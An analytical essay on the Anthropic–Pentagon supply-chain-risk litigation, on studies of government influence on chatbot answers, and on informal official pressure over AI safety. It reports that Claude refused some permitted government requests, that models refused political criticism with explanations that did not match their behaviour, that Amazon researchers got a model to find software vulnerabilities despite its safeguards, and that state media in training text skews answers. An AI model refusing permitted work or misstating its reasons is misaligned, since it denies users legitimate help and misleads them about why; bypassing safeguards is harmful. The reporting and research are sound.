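The best argument for the department concerns who should decide how the military uses its equipment. Congress and the courts already limit what soldiers may do, and voters can remove the officials who direct them. A supplier that adds its own limits takes some of that authority without the same accountability. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought Judge Lin had underestimated the uncertainty that arises when a crucial vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

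Two incidents gave the department reason to worry. In January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic gave to the court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. In 2025, Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the more restricted commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

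Michael also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Judge Lin regarded this as an offer of flexibility. But a commander who may have only minutes to act would see having to call a software company for permission as a very good reason to find another supplier.

The lack of a remote off switch doesn't answer every security concern either. The department will want newer models, and Anthropic trains each of them. At the argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a kill switch, because the model would still be unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The department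 tests each new version before using it, but testers find only the refusals they think to look for. A model that refused an unusual order in combat could cost lives, even if Anthropic had acted in good faith.

This is a strong reason to buy from another developer, but a weaker one for formally finding that Anthropic endangers national security. It also does not explain why the Treasury or the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude. The government conceded that the concern about unpredictable models applies to every developer.

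### The D.C. Circuit's finding of a refused contract term

The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a security risk under the 2018 law. They relied on Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude on a constitution and builds in refusals, Claude's past refusals of government users, and the dispute over the overseas operation.

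The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but it saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a $200 million contract in July 2025. After Amodei's essay in January 2026, the department kept negotiating, and it acted only when the talks failed.

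The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults. It said that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging executive action, and that the post was mostly about the clause Anthropic would not accept. In its view, the dispute was about a contract, and the First Amendment did not require the department to stay in a relationship it considered dangerous.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
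|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Protected speech | Anthropic's explanations of its limits, in private and in public | Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI |
| Reason for the penalty | Mainly public criticism | Refusal of "all lawful uses" |
| Burden of proof on motive | On Anthropic first, then on the government | On Anthropic |
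| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Notice to Anthropic | Officials should have given it before acting | Notice afterward was enough |
| Outcome | Penalties set aside | Exclusion upheld |

According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that statute is narrower. The two results can therefore coexist. The department and its contractors may not use Claude for the department's work, but other agencies may buy it, for instance through GSA's discount deal.

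### Which court is right about the motive

The D.C. Circuit's timeline is good evidence that officials were not punishing Anthropic for its general views on AI. The department knew those views when it signed the 2025 agreement, and it would be odd to wait so long to retaliate. But Judge Lin found that officials retaliated for something more recent, the public dispute of January and February. The timeline is little help in assessing that finding, because Anthropic's refusal of the clause and its public criticism came out together in Amodei's statement of February 26.

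The ultimatum is better evidence for the government. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before that statement and tied the threat to the contract term, so he presumably would not have carried it out if Anthropic had signed. But he chose the penalty before anyone had written a risk analysis, since Michael's memo is dated March 2. This suggests that the security finding was a pretext, though the motive behind it may not have been anger at criticism. Hegseth may simply have been bargaining hard, which retaliation law does not forbid unless refusing the term is itself protected speech. Judge Lin's order does not fully rule out hard bargaining as the explanation.

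The memo gave Judge Lin direct evidence of motive, because Michael counted the company's conduct in the press as part of the risk. In the passage that Reason reprints, the D.C. Circuit majority responds to Hegseth's post but does not discuss what Michael wrote about the press. The omission is significant because the department relied largely on the same memo to justify the exclusion. If officials had two motives, the result may depend on which side has to prove which motive caused the exclusion. Judge Lin put that burden on the government once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial factor, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

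The refused clause can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it cannot explain penalties as broad as an order to the whole government or Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's private business. A county that dropped its trash hauler only because he would not work Saturdays would have no reason to order every local business to stop hiring him. Judge Lin is persuasive about the broader penalties. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure, for which its conclusion about motive is easier to defend, though the majority should have addressed the memo.

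In court, the government also relied on a leaked note in which Amodei told employees that officials disliked Anthropic for not supporting the president. The note cannot have influenced the designation, because *The Information* published it the day after Hegseth signed.

### What counts as manipulating a product

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could affect more companies than its First Amendment ruling. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that Anthropic's influence over each new version of Claude was enough to meet the definition, because the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

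The statute's wording gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and it referred to "any person" where the older statute refers to an "adversary".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it should mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. She did not think Congress had meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Because she found that the law did not authorize the exclusion, she never reached the First Amendment question. (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk, which is the reverse of her argument.)

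Her reading is more sensible. Software companies routinely control how customers may use their products, for example by limiting the number of users or ending access when a license expires. Each of these practices affects the "operation" of a product so as to "deny" its use. Under the majority's definition, all of them would qualify as supply chain risks if an agency head found that exclusion was necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive would work. Those findings are supposed to limit the power, but the majority accepted Hegseth's "clean break" instead of examining in detail how each contractor used Claude. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary and argues that Congress described different threats when it debated the law.

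Judge Henderson also wrote that the company that replaces Anthropic would face this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Once officials have used a power of this kind, suppliers will remember it in their next negotiation. The technology trade group CCIA made a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could count as a risk.

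### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued mainly that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to hear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

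The exclusion stays in force in the meantime. The same three judges declined to suspend it in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They included Henderson, who later decided that the law did not permit the exclusion. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

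If the full court rehears the case, it could rule for Anthropic on the meaning of "manipulate" alone, without addressing speech. Judges generally prefer to avoid constitutional questions when a statute settles the case, so this is a likely way for Anthropic to win. Such a ruling would protect suppliers from this label but leave the disagreement over retaliation unresolved.

### What the rulings leave open about speech

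Both courts found protected speech in what Anthropic and Amodei said about AI, but neither decided whether Claude's answers or the enforcement of a usage policy count as speech. Judge Lin stated in a footnote that she was not ruling on Anthropic's separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal to accept the clause as a commercial decision and did not consider whether it might also be expression.

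A developer that refuses quietly therefore has a weak retaliation claim. It made no public statements for officials to retaliate against, so it would have to persuade a court that the refusal itself was speech. The Supreme Court's decision about military recruiters at law schools makes that difficult, because it treated a refusal as separate from its explanation. A developer that explains its limits publicly has a better claim under Judge Lin's approach. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the explanation helps only if the developer can prove that officials acted on it and not on the refusal. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. Companies would then have less evidence of retaliation, and the public would hear less about what officials had demanded.

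The rulings also leave open whether Anthropic could have sued over the ultimatum as coercion. Most coercion cases depend on whether an official's remark was a threat, and Hegseth's plainly was. But as Justice Jackson pointed out in *Vullo*, a court must also identify the speech the official was trying to suppress. That is harder here because Hegseth wanted to change what the military could do with Claude and did not ask Anthropic to withdraw its essays. If usage limits are ordinary conditions of sale, the threat may have been abusive without violating the First Amendment. If they express the company's values, as FIRE and its partners argued, the ultimatum looks much more like the pressure on the NRA's insurers.

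The D.C. Circuit's use of Claude's constitution may be the most important part of its decision for developers' value choices. The two disputed limits were only contract terms, so to find a risk in the product itself, the majority relied partly on the values Anthropic trains into its models. All the large developers train values into their models in some way, so any of them could meet the majority's definition if an agency head objected to its values.

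The department's next demand could concern legal advice instead of weapons. If Claude sometimes told officers that a planned operation was probably illegal, the department might want a version that leaves out legal doubts. Under *Rust*, the department could probably order such a version for its own use, just as it could tell a staff lawyer what to write about. But if Anthropic declined to train one, an official could call the refusal a denial of the product's function and exclude the company from every contractor's work for the department. Anthropic would then be defending what its model tells a reader, which is a much stronger speech claim than defending a limit on missiles. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the department could still answer that it acted only because the company refused a term the department considered essential.

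## What tests of model answers show about government influence

In the Anthropic dispute, officials announced their demands on social media. When officials make requests privately, outsiders can only look for signs of those requests in what the models write. Researchers have found patterns in chatbots' answers that match what several governments want, but have had much more trouble showing that any government caused those patterns.

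### The Oversight Board's flyers and limericks

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust but had no role in the paper.

The Board used seven prompts. Two were requests for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were yes-or-no opinion questions about whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or had given people good reasons to protest. The other two were requests for material that justified or depicted violence.

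Each model received these prompts about ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the others (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board named four targets in each place, such as the president, the ruling party or the government in general, and repeated every prompt five times. It collected 13,524 usable responses. All prompts were in English and came from Australia, so the user's language and location could not explain differences between countries.

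The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by answers) were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27, but even the low end is a large effect. It also varied greatly between models:

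| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two Gemini models differ, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from how developers train particular models. If Google had a company policy of protecting foreign leaders, both models would presumably follow it.

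Some models gave reasons that did not match their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and said it could not criticize "any other political leader" for use in a protest, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, though nobody in the test was in Thailand. The Board cautions that a model's explanation for refusing is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

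The country made no significant difference to how often the models refused the other requests. They refused 41% of the opinion questions for both permissive and restrictive places, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise supporting the permissive governments, which Chinese censors would probably not want. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. In 57% of those answers, the model's reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the similar answers about permissive places.

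Concern for the user's safety could explain part of the result. The flyer prompt began by saying that there was a protest in the country, and someone who hands out flyers against the Saudi crown prince in Riyadh may go to prison. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. The explanation does not fit the results for Taiwan, where protesting is legal and fairly safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places.

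The Board says that it cannot determine the cause, that it used few prompts and that models change often. It also tested the underlying models through cloud services, with the services' filters switched off, so people who use the companies' apps may get different answers.

### Four causes of the same refusal

If a model refuses to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, the user can't tell why from the refusal alone. The model may have learned from its training text that such criticism is a crime. The developer may have told it to respect Thai law, or made it cautious about protests in general. A Thai official may also have asked the company for help.

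A request from an official is probably the least likely cause of most of the Board's results. For example, Gemini 3 Pro refused every flyer against the king of Cambodia, and it is hard to imagine that Cambodia lobbied Google for this when larger countries had not.

The evidence that governments influence answers through training text is much stronger. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then further trained Llama 2, an open model, on this kind of material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts about China's politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's answers.

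The researchers also compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in different languages. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more answers in the local language favored its government compared with answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, but the experiment with Llama 2 shows that training text alone can produce the effect. A government that controls its newspapers can therefore influence an American chatbot without contacting the developer, and no rule against coercion would apply.

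Researchers can rule out general caution as the reason for a refusal by changing only where a request is set. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, and set each one in China, the United States and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organizers supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found the same pattern in censorship.

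This design shows what triggers a refusal but not who is responsible for it. Liu and colleagues say it cannot show whether regulation caused the difference. They also compared Chinese with American models on political and other harmful requests, and the gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political ones. But when they reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels among the eight models in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least that large, so the result could easily be chance.

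### China's binding rule

China is the easiest place to look for government influence because the government's demands are law. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu quote Article 4 of the measures in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The article requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. An American statute with these terms would clearly be viewpoint discrimination.

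Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch. By November 2025, 611 had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also audits how models answer sensitive questions. In 2025 it reported that a campaign against the abuse of AI had led companies to improve their filters for political content.

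Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the others less than 3%. Some Chinese models gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

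They then tested two other explanations. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, the language of the question should matter a great deal, but it mattered much less than where the developer was based. If Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should also have done much worse on 30 less sensitive topics, but the gap narrowed considerably on those topics.

One comparison comes close to a before-and-after test. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the rule, had the lowest refusal rate of the four, at 10%. Models from outside China changed little over the same period. But a single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that its academic origins might explain why it refused less. They conclude that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still very likely a major cause, because the law requires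 the restrictions, the regulator checks for them, and the refusals concentrate on the topics the law covers.

### India's advisory

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the model replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's rules for online platforms. On March 1, his ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Startups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that asked for warning labels instead of requiring permission.

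The episode resembles American jawboning more than Chinese regulation, because the ministry relied on existing rules and a letter whose legal force was doubtful. It would be a good test of official influence because the answer that offended the government and the timing are both known. But Google had announced in December 2023 that it would limit its chatbot's answers about elections, and India was about to hold one. If Gemini became more reluctant to discuss Modi that spring, either the minister's complaint or the election policy could be the reason.

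### How researchers measure political slant

In the United States, where officials mostly complain that chatbots lean left, researchers have tried to measure the lean, but the results depend heavily on the method.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that sends a model pairs of prompts taking opposite sides of an issue, such as one asking for the case for stricter gun laws and another for the case against them. An AI grader checks whether the model answered both with equal depth and quality. The test covered 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

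Anthropic used its own model to grade its competitors, which invites suspicion. It repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave credit to a polite, neutral reply that had not done what the user asked. This disagreement is about what fairness requires, and better software will not settle it. The test measures only whether a model will argue either side on request, so a model could score well and still give unrequested opinions elsewhere.

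To measure political bias, OpenAI graded answers to about 500 prompts with varying political slants. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test, as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out.

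The *Washington Post* got very different results in June 2026 when it asked six models about divisive political issues. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers.

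These figures probably exaggerate the slant that ordinary users see. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the newspaper limited answers to 30 words and that ChatGPT usually presented both sides under more realistic conditions. A 30-word answer has little room for a second side. But every model had the same limit, and Gemini still presented both sides 93% of the time, so the differences between the models are real.

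Other evidence supports the finding that models lean left. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. For 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The study measured how answers look to readers, which may matter more to a politician than any technical score, although readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias.

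A single score can hide differences in how a model treats users. Timoneda (2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a political question. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on both sides, and Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, while Grok adapted its answers only for conservatives. Developers mostly miss these differences because they test one question at a time and don't vary the user.

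### Before and after the "woke AI" order

Brookings ran the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the July 2025 order. In late 2025, its researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and compared the results with scores the researcher David Rozado published in 2024. They used Rozado's wording and asked each question three times. The mainstream chatbots that answered had stayed left of center, and only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. The *Washington Post* results suggest that the order had not made chatbots conservative by the following summer either.

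But the comparison covers a year or more in which the developers released new models and a new president took office, so it cannot isolate the order's effect. Quizzes are also a crude measure, since Grok moved right on one and was still classed as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

A left-right score may also miss government influence, because a developer under political pressure can reduce how much its model says about politics without making it more conservative. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after the order, refused quiz questions far more often than the previous version. Anthropic also rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions, much as the order requires of models sold to the government. Both changes are consistent with the order having influenced Anthropic, but also with the company's own account,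 since it had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, according to eWeek. Federal agencies may now ask vendors for the results of bias tests, which gives developers a reason to run them whatever they think of the order.

An unexplained change in a model's answers could mislead outsiders about its cause. In July 2025, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low fertility instead. If Musk had ordered the change privately, an outsider might have attributed it to the president's campaign against "woke" AI.

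Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. The average position hardly changed between versions, so a test that recorded only the average would have missed this difference.

### How to test a dated demand

The best way to detect official influence is to ask models the same questions before and after a demand with a known date, and to compare the answers from companies that received the demand with those from companies that did not. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which tracked models' answers over many months, recommends watching for changes around the time of new rules.

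Missouri's letters about chatbots' rankings of presidents would have suited this design, because the attorney general sent them to four companies but not to Anthropic. Suppose researchers had asked for that ranking every day and found that the four companies' chatbots put Trump last in 80% of answers before the letters and 50% afterward, while Anthropic's share fell from 70% to 65%. The four companies' drop would be 25 points larger than Anthropic's, and that difference would need an explanation that applied only to the companies that got letters.

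The researchers would need several safeguards:

- They should repeat each question many times over many days, because a model can answer differently from one run to the next.
- They should ask about subjects the letters did not mention, such as a ranking of British prime ministers. If those answers changed just as much, the company had probably released a new model or become more cautious in general.
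- They should put the same questions to a downloaded model whose weights nobody can change. If its scores moved, the fault would lie in the grading.
- They should test both the consumer app and the underlying model. A change only in the app would point to a system prompt or filter, and a change in both would suggest retraining.
- They should count refusals separately from opinions.

This design would largely separate the effect of an official's demand from the effects of training text, which does not change overnight, and of local laws already in force. It would be less able to separate out the effect of company caution. A developer that reads about Missouri's letters may adjust its model before it gets one, so Anthropic's figure might also fall, which would make the measured effect too small. A company that expects a complaint may even act before anyone writes a letter.

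The effects of demands aimed at the whole industry are harder to test. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). The statement covers all American developers, so researchers would have to compare answers on different subjects, or compare American developers with foreign ones that may not fear the FTC.

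The influence of private requests is the hardest to test for because outsiders don't know when the requests were made. The public database in the JAWBONE Act would supply some dates, at least for federal agencies. Even then, a sudden change in a model's answers after a phone call would not show that the call caused it.

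## Informal pressure in the name of safety

Officials press AI developers about children's safety and hacking as well as politics. The rule against coercion is the same for every subject, but the outcome can differ because what a state can lawfully threaten depends largely on what it can lawfully forbid.

### The same letter, sent twice

Suppose an attorney general writes to a developer in January about chatbot answers that rank the president last among recent presidents: "My office enforces this state's consumer protection law. If your chatbot is still giving the answers described below in 30 days, we will see you in court." In June, the attorney general sends the same letter about detailed suicide methods that the chatbot gave a user who had said she was 15.

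| | Letter about the ranking | Letter about suicide methods |
|---|---|---|
| Would a reasonable company see a threat? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the state forbid these answers directly? | No | Probably, with a narrow law |
| Does the demand target a viewpoint? | Yes | No |
| Does a good motive excuse the threat? | No | No |
| Likely result | Unconstitutional | Lawful if the demand stays narrow |

None of the factors in the coercion test depends on the subject of the speech, so both letters are threats. Neither is unlawful for that reason alone, because a court must also find that it infringed a right to speak or to receive speech.

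If chatbot answers have First Amendment protection, the state cannot forbid the ranking, which is an opinion about a public official. Banning answers that give suicide methods is harder to justify than it seems, because no general exception to the First Amendment covers speech about suicide. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a Minnesota nurse had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged two people to kill themselves. The state's highest court struck down bans on "advising" and "encouraging" suicide but upheld the ban on "assisting" it, which can cover instructions to a particular person. By that reasoning, a law against giving detailed methods to a user who appears to be a child would probably survive even strict scrutiny.

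A small change in wording could make the suicide letter unlawful. If the attorney general demanded that the chatbot stop discussing suicide with teenagers, the demand would also cover crisis line numbers, homework on *Romeo and Juliet* and advice to a girl worried about a friend. In its decision on violent video games, the Supreme Court said that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". A cautious developer might block all these conversations even if the attorney general objected only to discussion of suicide methods.

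The letter about suicide does not target a viewpoint, because it applies equally to a chatbot that condemns suicide while listing methods. It would target one if it also covered arguments for legalizing assisted dying.

A sincere belief that the ranking is unfair would not help the attorney general's case. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about outdoor signs, the Supreme Court held that a harmless motive does not save a rule that restricts speech based on its content. The suicide letter is defensible because the state could prove a strong reason for a narrow law, not because the attorney general means well. But a bad motive can make even that letter unlawful. If five chatbots described the same suicide methods and the attorney general wrote only to the company whose chatbot had ranked the president last, that company would have a good retaliation claim.

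The threatened consequence also matters. An attorney general who threatens to sue over a violation will have to prove it to a judge. If the letter instead threatened to delay the company's data center permit, the company would be penalized before any judge reviewed the demand.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models before release with the help of outside experts, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to prioritize research on harms such as bias and privacy violations.

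The White House said at the time that it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. Companies had a reason to cooperate, since they might influence the rules. But a court would be unlikely to treat a proposed law alone as a threat, because proposing laws is ordinary politics. That October, Biden issued the order, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. The duty applied whether or not a company had signed, which suggests officials were not punishing refusal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

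The effect of the commitments is hard to judge because some of the companies were already testing their models with outside experts. But the commitments did create specific public promises, and a company that breaks one may face a claim for deceptive business practices. That claim would be much stronger than Missouri's complaint about the ranking of presidents. The commitments had almost no effect on what models say about politics, except perhaps through the research on bias.

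### Letters about children

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies after news reports of chatbots having sexually suggestive conversations with minors. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, they told the companies to include guardrails against sexualizing children in their policies and ended by warning, "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

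The National Association of Attorneys General said the letter proposed no specific enforcement actions, but a company would still have taken it as a threat. The senders could all sue, and they wrote that companies have "a legal obligation" to children as consumers (Engadget, *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*). But states have long had more power to keep sexual material from children than from adults, so on that subject the attorneys general were mostly threatening to use powers they had. Their complaint about "emotionally manipulative" chatbots had a weaker legal basis, because a sad story could fit that description.

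In December 2025, attorneys general wrote to 13 companies asking for safety tests, recall procedures and warnings. They also asked each company to schedule a meeting and commit to changes by January 16, 2026, and they listed deaths, including that of a 76-year-old. According to BABL AI, they argued that encouraging crime, drug use or self-harm is illegal in many places, as is giving mental health advice without a license. Citing these laws made the demand easier to defend, but licensing law is a poor fit for much of what chatbots say, since a state can more easily stop a chatbot from claiming to be a therapist than from talking to a lonely person.

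OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The letters may have contributed to these changes, but parents had also sued both companies, and the FTC had ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions.

### Testing before release

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a Commerce Department testing center access to their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued the testing. Google, xAI and Microsoft have also submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

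Trump put voluntary testing on a more formal basis on June 2, 2026, with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough of hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

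Testing raises few speech problems on its own, since officials ask to examine a model's hacking skills, not to change its opinions. Pressure can come from what happens after the test. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary "in form" and notes how much institutional machinery it creates. Under the order, nothing in the testing section authorizes mandatory licensing, but another section preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

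A developer can more easily refuse a testing center that has no power to punish it. But in November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the center, which had been renamed again by then, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If testers answer to people who can influence export orders and contracts, a developer may treat the testers' technical suggestions as instructions.

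Officials can also use security as a reason to limit testing. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". British government testers might have found flaws that American testers missed.

### Anthropic refuses a request

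On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

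David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both Sacks's account and the company's. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a license. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

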